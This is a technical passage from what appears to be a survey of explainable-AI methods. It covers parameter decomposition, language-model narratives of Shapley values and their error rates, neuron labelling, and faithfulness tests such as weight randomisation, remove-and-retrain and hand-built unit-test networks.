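The first test of the method used handwritten digits and a network with one bilinear layer. Most eigenvalues were close to zero, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors looked like parts of digits, such as the horizontal stroke of a 5. They were also consistent between training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical. In networks trained without added noise, the eigenvectors emphasised a few outlying pixels, so overfitting could be detected without running the network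 on any images.

Another test, where the correct answer was known, came from a public challenge to work out the rule a network had been trained on. The network had to return "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. The method does not work on the challenge's original network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear one on the same task. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and its eigenvector matched the target picture.

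The same restriction applies to anyone who receives a finished ReLU network. New networks may lose little performance by using bilinear layers. In the language models that Pearce and colleagues trained, these layers performed about as well as common alternatives for the same training time, and slightly worse for the same amount of data. But a single bilinear layer can represent only interactions between pairs of inputs. Interactions among three or more inputs require further layers, and then one matrix no longer describes the whole network. Pearce and colleagues also warn that eigenvectors may mix several concepts when many eigenvalues are large, because the eigenvectors must be at right angles to each other.

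### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an ordinary trained network into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. A component may involve many units, so the method can separate functions even when a single unit takes part in several.

Braun and colleagues tested their version on the network that calculates 100 functions with 50 units. They estimated each component's importance from gradients, kept only the most important ones for each batch of inputs and trained these to reproduce the network's outputs. The method found a component for each function. Switching off half of the components while keeping the relevant ones usually raised the error only slightly, but switching off the relevant ones raised it sharply. Some components partly represented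 a second function, and many were smaller than they should have been. The method also needs a lot of computing resources, because each component has as many weights as the whole network.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation required by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which computes one weighted sum of its inputs and adds fixed multiples of it to the outputs. For each piece and input, a small helper network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1. Training penalises high values of g and any change in the network's output, so g can be low only if the network does not need the piece for that input.

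On the same type of network, the method split the weights into the hidden layer into 100 pieces, one for each function. It treated the weights out of the hidden layer as a single block, whereas the earlier method had split them into 100 components. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey believe the earlier split was a mistake caused by a poorly chosen setting. Their method also depends on a setting, the penalty on g. If the penalty is too low, several pieces share one function, and if it is too high, the pieces no longer reproduce the outputs well.

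The running example shows that the answer may not be unique. Its input weight matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and is already a single rank-one piece. Splitting it into two pieces, one per hidden unit, satisfies the same criteria, because each input with x1 ≠ x2 needs exactly one piece either way. The single piece describes a comparison of x1 with x2, while the two pieces describe separate detectors.

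Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They search for the combination of reductions to the unneeded pieces that does the most damage, which is a stricter test than reducing those pieces at random. Linsefors (2026), who worked on that study, notes in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that the method found fewer active pieces in the model's fully connected layers than those layers have units. Linsefors takes this as one reason to doubt that the units are in superposition. The count alone is not conclusive, since a small number of pieces could still overlap on the same units.

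## Putting an explanation into words

Tables of scores, plots and maps of hidden units require a reader who knows how to interpret them. A loan applicant usually doesn't, so many explanations are written as text. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, point out that the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions the right to a "clear and meaningful explanation".

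### Four ways to produce the text

| Procedure | Input | Access to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template | Scores, input values and the prediction | None |
| Reading out a rule | An extracted rule and the case it covers | None, although the extraction method has already run the network |
| Rewriting scores with a language model | Scores, input values, the prediction and a description of the data | None |
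| Training a model to produce explanations with its predictions | The case and the predicted class | The text generator can use the classifier's internal features |

A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "Input __ raised the output by __". More elaborate templates can describe the shape of an input's effect. *CLE-SH* (2024) fits a straight line, a parabola and an S-shaped curve to an input's Shapley values and reports whichever fits best. For the running example, |x1 − x2|, it would probably report the parabola, which fits the average curve but not the V-shaped curves of single records.

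In words, the rule "if x1 > 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5, then class 1" becomes "The network chose class 1 because x1 is above 0.5 and x2 is not." The word "because" adds a claim about how the network reached its answer, but a surrogate's rule can match the answer without matching how the network reached it. If the rules vote, as ECLAIRE's do, the text should also mention any rules for another class that the input satisfies.

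Hendricks and colleagues published an early example of joint training, *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016). They added a text generator to a convolutional image classifier, as *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) describes. One part of the training loss rewards sentences that resemble human-written ones, and another rewards sentences that distinguish the class from others. Neither part measures whether the classifier used the features that the sentence mentions. *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* (2017) describes the sentences as post-hoc rationalisations. The second part of the loss improved the sentences on standard measures of text quality even when the generator did not receive the class at test time. A high score therefore doesn't show that a sentence explains the prediction.

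Language models that explain their own answers have a similar weakness. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts that most affect a model's answers with those in its explanations. Tests on three language models revealed explanations that were plausible but unfaithful.

### One prediction, two faithful sentences

At (0.9, 0.2), the running example has an output of 0.7. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the inputs scores of 0.9 and −0.2, while their Shapley values are 0.7 and 0. The same template turns these scores into two sentences:

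- "The first input raised the output by 0.9, and the second lowered it by 0.2."
- "The first input raised the output by 0.7, and the second made no difference."

Both sentences accurately describe their scores, but neither explains why they disagree. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), either method would give a third explanation, that the second input raised the output by 0.3.

Naming the baseline would explain the third version, but not the conflict between the first two, which share a baseline. To resolve that conflict, a sentence has to describe the joint effect of x1 and x2: "Compared with 0, an x2 of 0.2 raises the output by 0.2 if x1 is 0, and lowers it by 0.2 if x1 is 0.9."

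A language model that puts the scores into words starts from the same numbers as the template, so its version may be more fluent but will contain the same conflict.

### Narratives from Shapley values

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to turn Shapley values into short stories. They gave it a description of the dataset, an explanation of how Shapley values work, the prediction, and each input's value and score. They then asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences that covers the most important inputs and ends with a summary.

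Asking for a plausible story can lead a language model to add details that are not in the data. In one of the paper's examples, the table lists a rejected loan applicant as renting, but GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lives in "their own house". Five of the data scientists in the paper's surveys objected that the stories contained assumptions that were not necessarily correct.

In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) added an automatic grader. One GPT-4o prompt writes the narrative, others score its accuracy, completeness and style, and a formula scores its length. They generated 2,197 narratives from 169 explanations and scored each quality from 0 to 4. When the writing prompt included no examples, the narratives averaged 4.0 for accuracy and completeness, but only 2.5 for style and 0.9 for length. With one handwritten example and three that the grader had approved, all four averages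 were between 3.7 and 3.8.

The grader's accuracy scores matched people's on 48 of 50 test narratives, but on one malware dataset it gave every narrative 0 for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues suspect that comparisons such as "the larger file size" were the cause, because the grader had no information about typical file sizes.

### Errors in sign, rank and value

In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) developed a more specific check. A second language model receives the narrative but not the scores. For each input mentioned, it extracts the value, the sign (whether the input raised or lowered the prediction) and the importance rank. A program then compares these with the original table. The check caught all 60 narratives the researchers had generated from scrambled scores, and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct ones.

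Van den Bulck and colleagues used this kind of check on five language models in November 2026. They took 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education, and had each model describe the three inputs with the largest scores. The table gives the average share of errors.

| Language model | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 7.6% |
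| GPT-4.1 | 0.2% | 5.6% | 9.4% |
| Mistral Large | 5.0% | 10.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.5% | 28.8% | 27.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 7.1% | 23.8% | 27.2% |

The rank figures look worse than they are, because swapping two inputs counts as two errors. Sign errors are more serious, because they reverse an input's effect. In 86% of them, the narrative presented an input that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the employment data, for example, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had this much experience, so the narratives for women contained more errors, although the language model made the same mistake for both sexes.

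Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found the same tendency by reversing the signs of the scores before passing them to the language model. Depending on the model, 15% to 31% of the signs in the narratives matched the original scores, whereas a faithful narrative would have repeated the reversed signs. In the student data, the models most often changed the sign for past failures, which counted as an advantage under the reversed scores.

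The models explained in these experiments were random forests, but a language model that receives only scores should make similar errors with a multilayer network. Strong interactions between inputs could make these errors more common. If a high income lowers one applicant's score because of another input, the correct sentence sounds implausible, and a language model may replace it with a more plausible one.

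Feeding the errors back to the language model can remove most of them. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started with 100 narratives from the worst of four runs. In each round, an evaluator extracted the claims and listed the mismatches, and a narrator revised the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of narratives with detected errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. More detailed correction instructions did not help, leaving 8 or 9 narratives with detected errors. Adding a step to improve the flow of the text lowered rank accuracy on four of the five datasets. The same evaluator guided the revisions and counted the remaining errors, so these figures exclude any errors it could not detect.

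### Effects on readers

Martens and colleagues asked 68 people questions about credit decisions, using stories for half the questions and plots of the Shapley values for the other half.

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary gives the reason for the decision? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changing two inputs affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
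| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |

The small difference on the third question could be due to chance. The large difference on the first partly results from the study's design, because every story had to end with a summary and the question asked for one. The second question is also an odd test of Shapley values, which don't generally determine what happens when an input changes. When participants made the credit decision themselves, 44.1% agreed with the model in both conditions.

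*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested adding text to plots rather than replacing them. In the pre-registered experiment, 128 people rated seven visual explanations with and without a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People with the least experience of such explanations gained the most.

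These are participants' own ratings, not tests of what they understood. The prompt also asked for any relevant accuracy improvements from the original studies, and one text reported that heatmaps had increased defect detection from 82% to 93%. Information like this could increase trust without making the model clearer.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used language models as readers to test whether a written narrative improves decisions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had to judge how far off a forecast of household energy use was. They were right 45.0% of the time without a narrative, 47.9% with the correct one, and 45.8% with one written for a different week. None of these differences was statistically significant. Average confidence rose from 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative to 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with the wrong one, although the increase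 with the wrong narrative narrowly missed statistical significance.

In another experiment, Lukassen and colleagues tested the forecasting model on consumption figures that were unrealistic for the season. The readers flagged 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without a narrative, but only 15% with one. The narratives described the scores for the distorted inputs as if nothing were unusual. People may react differently, but the risk is serious enough to justify showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the text, as the paper suggests.

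### Text labels for hidden units

Language models can also label hidden units. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the units of an older language model, GPT-2 XL, in three steps:

1. Describe: show GPT-4 the passages that activate a unit most, with the activity at each word on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what they have in common.
2. Simulate: give GPT-4 only this description and some further passages, and have it predict the unit's activity at each word.
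3. Score: calculate how closely the predicted activity follows the real activity, usually as a correlation.

Of about 307,000 labels, just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and most scored far lower. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the same three steps with GPT-4o for units that respond to images or text. The method sets negative activity to 0, so a label cannot describe what a unit does when its activity is negative.

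A wrong label can still get a high score. The unit h1 in the running example calculates ReLU(x1 − x2), so the records that activate it most are close to (1, 0). A language model might describe it as "x1 is above 0.5 and x2 is below 0.5". If the model then predicts 10 whenever this condition holds and 0 otherwise, its predictions have a correlation of 0.82 with h1 over the whole square. But they are 0 at (0.45, 0.05), where h1 is 0.4. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) warns that labels based only on the highest activations are not robust and are easy to manipulate.

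The score also doesn't measure how the unit affects the output. A unit with an output weight of 0 has no effect, however well a label predicts its activity. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether each unit with a GPT-2 XL label responded to all mentions of the concept in its label and to nothing else, and whether it played a causal role in how the model used that concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy".

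As of 2026, researchers still disagree about whether individual units have single meanings, so a label is best treated as a hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap's work suggests giving each unit two descriptions, one of what activates it and one of what it adds to the output. In a small network on tabular data, an analyst can often write these descriptions without a language model, because the weights of a first-layer unit give its exact formula.

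### Writing conditions, ranges and joint effects

The explanation "higher income raises the score" is false if the effect reverses above some income or depends on the applicant's debts. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe how such sentences mislead. If a bank advises an applicant to increase an account balance from $4,000 to $14,000, the applicant will probably assume that an even higher balance would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold after two years of saving. With a complex model, either assumption may be wrong.

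One proposal is to add an explanation card that states the limits of the advice. In the example given, the advice to save 100 Deutschmarks holds for any higher amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. The card also includes a warning that a change in job or number of dependants may alter the decision.

Their example model is a decision tree, whose regions are boxes, so they are easy to put into words. For a multilayer network, it can be very hard to prove that a piece of advice holds throughout a box, so a card may have to give the result of a test on a sample instead. The running example is simple enough for a proof. If outputs above 0.5 count as class 1, the card could read: "Lowering x2 to 0.3 or less gives class 1, as long as x1 is at least 0.9."

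Other functions from earlier sections show what a sentence should include:

| Behaviour | Misleading sentence | Better sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal: running example at (0.9, 0.2) | "Raising x2 lowers the output." | "With x1 at 0.9, raising x2 lowers the output until x2 reaches 0.9, then raises it." |
| Joint effect: running example at (1, 1) | "Neither input matters." | "Either input alone would raise the output to 1, but together they cancel out." |
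| Threshold: ReLU(x − 10) | "A higher x raises the fee." | "There is no fee up to 10. Each unit above 10 adds 1." |
| Saturation: 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 | "A higher x raises the output." | "The output rises until x reaches 1, then stays the same." |

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, offers a vocabulary for joint effects. The method compares an input's effect on its own, with the other inputs at reference values, with its effect in context, with the other inputs at their actual values. It then assigns one of six labels:

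- Inactive: neither effect is large enough to matter.
- Standalone: the two effects are about the same.
- Amplified: the effect is larger in context.
- Redundant: the effect is smaller in context because the other inputs already have much the same effect.
- Gated: the effect is smaller in context, but the other inputs don't replace it.
- Reversed: the two effects have opposite signs.

At (0.9, 0.2), with (0, 0) as the reference, x2 has an effect of 0.2 on its own and −0.2 in context, so its label is "reversed". With reference values from the whole square, the effects are 0.007 on its own and 0.29 in context, and the label changes to "amplified". The text therefore has to include the reference as well as the label.

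On real datasets, 45% to 57% of pairs of inputs with nearly equal Shapley values received different labels, so a narrative that contains only these values would often describe different behaviour in the same way. Interaction values don't always determine the wording either, because they can be equal for an input that another input replaces and an input that another input blocks.

Calculating the shape of a curve is safer than relying on a language model to identify it. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports that language models given only a few points from an unknown function tend to continue it as a straight line or in a single direction, and may not name its shape reliably. More data reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024), GPT-4 received whole curves as text and found the largest jump in 27 of 31.

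### Checking the text

An analyst can check an explanation in five steps:

1. Extract the claims. Someone who has not seen the scores, or a second language model, lists the value, sign and rank that the text gives for each input. Claims about what would happen if an input changed go on a separate list, as do reasons that go beyond the scores.
2. Compare the values, signs and ranks with the original table. Check words such as "high" against the data, and remove any reason that has no source.
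3. Test every claim about behaviour on the network. For "raising x2 lowers the output", vary x2 over the whole range that the sentence implies, with the other inputs fixed. For a joint effect of two inputs, compare the outputs with neither, either and both at their actual values.
4. Correct the text and repeat the first three steps, because a revision can introduce new errors.
5. Check whether the case lies outside the range of the training data, and show any warning separately from the narrative.

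Automatic extraction can make mistakes. When Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand, 94 were completely correct. A person should therefore check the extracted claims too when a decision is important.

The third step catches errors that a comparison with the scores cannot, such as taking a Shapley value of 0 to mean that changing the input would have no effect.

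## Testing whether an explanation is right

A text explanation can accurately report feature relevance scores that misdescribe the network. Surrogates, rules and plots can mislead in the same way. The tests below detect different faults, so an explanation can pass one and fail another.

### Fidelity on held-out and shifted inputs

The first test of a surrogate compares its outputs with the network's on inputs not used to fit it. A surrogate can score well on the records used to fit it just by memorising them, as the comparison of rule extractors showed.

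An ordinary held-out sample covers only the range of the original records. In the running example, |x1 − x2|, suppose every record has x1 above 0.5 and x2 below 0.5. The surrogate x1 − x2 then has an R² of 1 on any held-out part of these records. Over the whole square, its R² is −5 because it returns negative numbers wherever x2 is larger than x1. An analyst should therefore also hold out a second set chosen to differ from the other records, such as the most recent records or those in the highest tenth of an important input.

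A surrogate model that closely matches the network's outputs on test inputs can stand in for the network on similar inputs, but its coefficients may still be wrong, because very different coefficients can fit equally well when input features are strongly correlated.

Relevance scores produce no outputs to compare, but they do imply how far the output should move when the inputs change. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity, which is the average squared gap between the implied change and the actual one:

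infidelity = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

Here I is a random change to the inputs and φ holds the scores per unit of each input. This is how two methods do on the running example at (0.9, 0.2), with a baseline of (0, 0):

| Change | Actual drop in output | Drop implied by integrated gradients | Drop implied by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set x1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Set x2 to 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
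| Set both to 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Lower x1 by 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| Lower x2 by 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |

Over the first three changes, Shapley values have about half the infidelity of integrated gradients (0.027 against 0.053). Over the last two, only integrated gradients is exact. A low infidelity therefore shows only that the scores predict the effect of the kind of change the analyst tested. Sarpong and Commey also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who found that a method that ranked highest on one such measure often ranked lowest on another.

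Unusual inputs can also make an explanation misleading. According to Sarpong and Commey, Slack and colleagues showed that a model can discriminate on real data and still get explanations from LIME and KernelSHAP that make it look fair. Both methods run the model on combinations of input values that never occur in real data, where the model can behave differently. Comparing the outputs an explanation implies with the model's actual outputs on real records is a good safeguard.

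### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back, and compared the explanation's scores with the originals after each step. In a second test, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its scores with those of a network trained on the true labels. Scores that stay the same in either test cannot describe what the network learned.

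The networks included a multilayer network trained on small images of digits and clothing. Randomising layers changed the gradients substantially, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same picture however many layers were random.

When the weights were randomised, the sizes of the scores from integrated gradients and gradient times input still followed the original ranking, but the correlation between the signed scores and the originals dropped to about zero almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the input dominates the product of input and gradient. For example, a black pixel has a value of 0, so it scores 0 whatever the weights are.

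Tabular data can have the same problem. If one input has a value of 100 and another a value of 1, and random weights give each a slope anywhere between −1 and 1, gradient times input ranks the first above the second in 99.5% of cases. Standardising the inputs reduces the effect.

The comparison also has to keep the signs. At (0.9, 0.2) in the running example, integrated gradients gives scores of 0.9 and −0.2. Reversing the output weight of h1 changes them to −0.9 and 0.2, but an analyst who compares only sizes would see no change. Reversing the output weight of h2 correctly leaves the scores unchanged, because h2 is off at that point. A fair test therefore averages over many cases. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) recounts that integrated gradients passes once the signs are kept, and argues that methods can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights.

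Because Garson's algorithm ignores the output weights, randomising the output layer changes the predictions but none of its scores.

Passing these checks proves only that the scores depend on the weights or on the labels. Scores produced by arbitrarily scrambling the weights would pass too, so Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient.

### Removing inputs and retraining

If a method ranks inputs correctly, removing its top-ranked inputs should hurt accuracy more than removing others. However, a network may also do badly just because it has never seen inputs with parts missing. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) to separate the two causes:

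1. Rank the inputs by their scores.
2. Replace the top share of them with an uninformative value, such as the average, in both the training and the test records.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the changed records and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger shares, with several training runs (the paper used five), and with a random ranking for comparison.

In a check on artificial data, the retrained model lost no accuracy until 75% of the inputs had been removed, which was when the removal reached the informative ones. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that many popular methods did no better on the test than a random ranking.

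Later work found several ways the result can mislead. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that the new network can learn from the pattern of removals. If a method removes x1 from records of one class and x2 from records of the other, the network can tell the classes apart by which value is missing. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) found that inputs with negative scores stay in the data and can reveal the answer. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a bias towards blurry explanations, mainly a concern for images.

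Redundant inputs are a more common problem in tables. If the data contain copies of an input, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed, as the 2018 paper acknowledges.

In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) applied the test to five methods on two tabular datasets. The methods were SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients, gradient times input and Katakam's own AGOP-IxG, which filters the gradient before multiplying it by the input. Katakam averaged each method's scores into one ranking and removed the same inputs from every record, so the pattern of removals could not reveal the class.

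The five methods barely differed. When 0% to 50% of the inputs were removed, average accuracy ranged from 78.8% to 80.1% across the methods on the Adult income data, where the original network reached 81.5%. On the credit card data, it ranged from 74.9% to 76.7%, compared with 77.4% for the original network. Katakam concludes that all five find comparably important inputs.

The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. It had no random ranking for comparison, so it cannot show that any method beat chance. In the credit card data, about 78% of customers did not default, so always predicting "no default" would have been slightly more accurate than the original network. The Adult data have a separate column for each category, and the other columns reveal the value of a removed one. Removing the top 5% to 10% of the Adult inputs raised accuracy to about 82% for four of the five methods.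 Katakam suggests that the new networks switched to correlated inputs, but that would explain unchanged accuracy better than higher accuracy. The increase more likely came from less overfitting.

If a ranking clearly beats a random one on this test, that shows its top inputs held information about the labels that the other inputs could not replace. This evidence is about newly trained networks, so it only indirectly supports a claim about the network being explained.

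### Repeating with other seeds and baselines

Repeating an explanation can reveal three different kinds of instability, and each has its own remedy.

Rerunning an explanation method on the same network with a new random seed measures its sampling error. LIME and KernelSHAP have this error, unlike exact calculations. If the highest-ranked inputs change between runs, the method needs more samples.

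Retraining the network with a new seed shows whether the explanation is specific to one network or holds for the task. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared explanations from pairs of models that made the same predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the top three inputs differed, and in 8.0% all three did. The paper attributes this to real differences between the models, so both explanations in a pair can be correct. An analyst describing the data should report only what still holds after retraining, while someone auditing a deployed network needs the explanation of that network.

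Changing the baseline changes the question. For example, the integrated-gradients score of x2 at (0.9, 0.2) moved from −0.2 to 0.3 when the baseline changed. A conclusion that holds for several sensible baselines needs fewer qualifications.

A related measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the scores when the input moves within a small radius. In the running example, (0.55, 0.5) and (0.45, 0.5) both give an output of 0.05. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 0.55 and −0.5 at the first point but −0.45 and 0.5 at the second. The Shapley values change only from 0.05 and 0 to 0 and 0.05. The large jump in integrated gradients correctly reflects the slopes, which reverse at the diagonal.

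Stability therefore proves that a result is repeatable. A method that gave every input the same score would pass all of these tests.

### Training networks on a known rule

To find out whether scores are correct, researchers need cases where they know the answer. Katakam generated 5,000 records with 20 standardised inputs and three classes. A formula gives each class a score, and after the addition of some noise, the class with the highest score becomes the label. The three tasks used different formulas:

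- Linear: three weighted sums of the first five inputs.
- Sparse nonlinear: sin(x1) + x2², x3x4 + x5, and cos(x1 + x2) + x4².
- Interaction: x1x2 + x3, x4x5 + x6, and x1x4 + x2x5.

The remaining 14 or 15 inputs are irrelevant. For each task, Katakam trained a network with four hidden layers of 256, 256, 128 and 64 ReLU units, and repeated everything with four seeds. Test accuracy was 92.1% on the linear task, 85.1% on the sparse task and 84.0% on the interaction task. The table shows how well each method's ranking correlated with the true ranking, averaged over correctly classified cases.

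| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |

The next table shows the share of total relevance that each method placed on irrelevant inputs. Spreading the relevance evenly would give 75%, 75% and 70%.

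| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 6.6% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| LIME | 17.2% | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| SHAP | 16.0% | 40.9% | 49.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 24.5% | 45.3% | 52.6% |
| Gradient times input | 29.9% | 46.1% | 53.6% |

Part of the fall in rank correlation comes from the measure itself, because all irrelevant inputs have a true score of exactly 0 and so tie. A method that ranks the relevant inputs perfectly but gives the others small, unequal scores can reach a correlation of at most 0.76 on the linear task, where five inputs are relevant. On the other tasks, only two to four inputs affect the winning class's score. If the true relevance scores are based on that score alone, as they are on the linear task, the maximum is between 0.52 and 0.62 on the sparse task and between 0.62 and 0.70 on the interaction task.

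LIME dropped from 91% of this maximum on the linear task to about a third on the interaction task. SHAP fell from 84% to between 67% and 75%, and integrated gradients from 73% to between 62% and 70%. LIME therefore does fail on the interaction task, probably because it averages out slopes that change sign. The evidence that interactions hurt the other methods is much weaker than it looks from the raw figures.

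The definition of the true relevance scores is also open to question. For the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam multiplied each input by the slope of the generating formula, which is gradient times input applied to the formula instead of the network. For x3x4 + x5, with x3 and x4 at 1 and x5 at 0.8, this definition gives 1, 1 and 0.8, so x5 ranks last. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of 0 divide the product between its two inputs and give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so x5 ranks first. Both methods would lose points here even if they were calculated exactly on a network that had learned the formula perfectly.

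A classifier can be perfect without reproducing the formulas, because its probabilities depend only on the differences between the three class scores. Adding x1 to all three scores would leave every prediction unchanged but change the relevance of x1 to the winning score.

An explanation method can be correct to assign relevance to irrelevant inputs, because the network may use them. The networks reached 100% accuracy on their training records, including those whose labels the noise had changed, so they had probably learned to use some irrelevant inputs. Katakam accepts this for misclassified cases and excludes them, but the same network made the correct predictions, so those may also depend on irrelevant inputs. AGOP-IxG suppresses directions in which the output rarely varies across the training data, which lowers the share of relevance it assigns to irrelevant inputs even where the network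 uses them.

AGOP-IxG also has the same form as the benchmark's ground truth, a slope multiplied by an input, and its author designed the benchmark. Its lead is a reason for others to test it on tasks that define the ground truth differently.

### Building networks by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks themselves, so they knew what each network computes. Each network has one kind of behaviour, as in a unit test for software. The true scores come from replacing inputs with a baseline, usually 0. The table gives the mean squared error of each method's scores on five of the tests.

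| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| LIME, linear | 0 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

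In the conflict test, a yes-or-no input c cancels the effect of a continuous input x. The three gradient-based methods fail by scoring both inputs 0, because the cancellation switches off the hidden unit and makes the slope zero. These methods did better on networks trained to do the same task, where integrated gradients had an error of 0.060. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over several units.

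Some of the other errors are differences in definition. Suppose x would add 3 on its own and c cancels it. Lee and colleagues add x first and c second, so their true scores are 3 for x and −3 for c. Shapley values average over both orders and give 1.5 and −1.5.

The interaction test, in which c determines the weight of x, has a similar problem. Suppose the weight is 1 when c = 0 and 3 when c = 1. At x = 2 and c = 1 the output is 6, and the official answer attributes all 6 to x and nothing to c. Shapley values attribute 4 to x and 2 to c. Someone who wants to know whether c matters would find the Shapley values more useful, though the test counts them as an error.

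KernelSHAP's large errors probably come from poor estimation of the Shapley values. Lee and colleagues attribute them to its linear surrogate, but with enough samples that surrogate returns exact Shapley values for any model. The sampled Shapley values estimate the same quantity and came much closer to the truth.

Another test was meant to check whether methods can give relevance to an input whose value of 0 carries information, such as a heart rate of zero. Gradient times input failed with an error of 11.9, while most other methods had no error. However, the test doesn't check this, because the published formula replaces the input with 0, so an input that is already 0 has a true score of 0.

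Lee and colleagues measured max-sensitivity instead of error for a function with an abrupt change of slope. On trained networks, max-sensitivity was 96.6 for gradient times input, 17.9 for integrated gradients and 1.0 for sampled Shapley values.

The tests also revealed a software fault. In one network, some inputs add the same amount to every class score and so cannot affect the probabilities. The version of DeepLIFT in Captum, a popular software library, gave these inputs so much relevance that its error was 62.9. Captum had applied a normalisation step to the probabilities instead of the class scores, and correcting this reduced the error to 0.

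Passing a unit test proves that the method and its software handle one behaviour correctly, as the test defines it. A practitioner can build such a test, like the running example, in minutes. If a method gives unexpected scores on the running example, those scores need an explanation before anyone relies on the method for a larger network.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explained models for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They looked for differences in the top inputs, their order and their signs, and paid little attention to the exact scores.

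Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into six measures and applied them to six explanation methods. Their models included a multilayer network trained on COMPAS, a dataset with seven inputs for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants. Disagreement was at least as strong for the network as for logistic regression, and it was stronger on a credit dataset with 20 inputs than on COMPAS.

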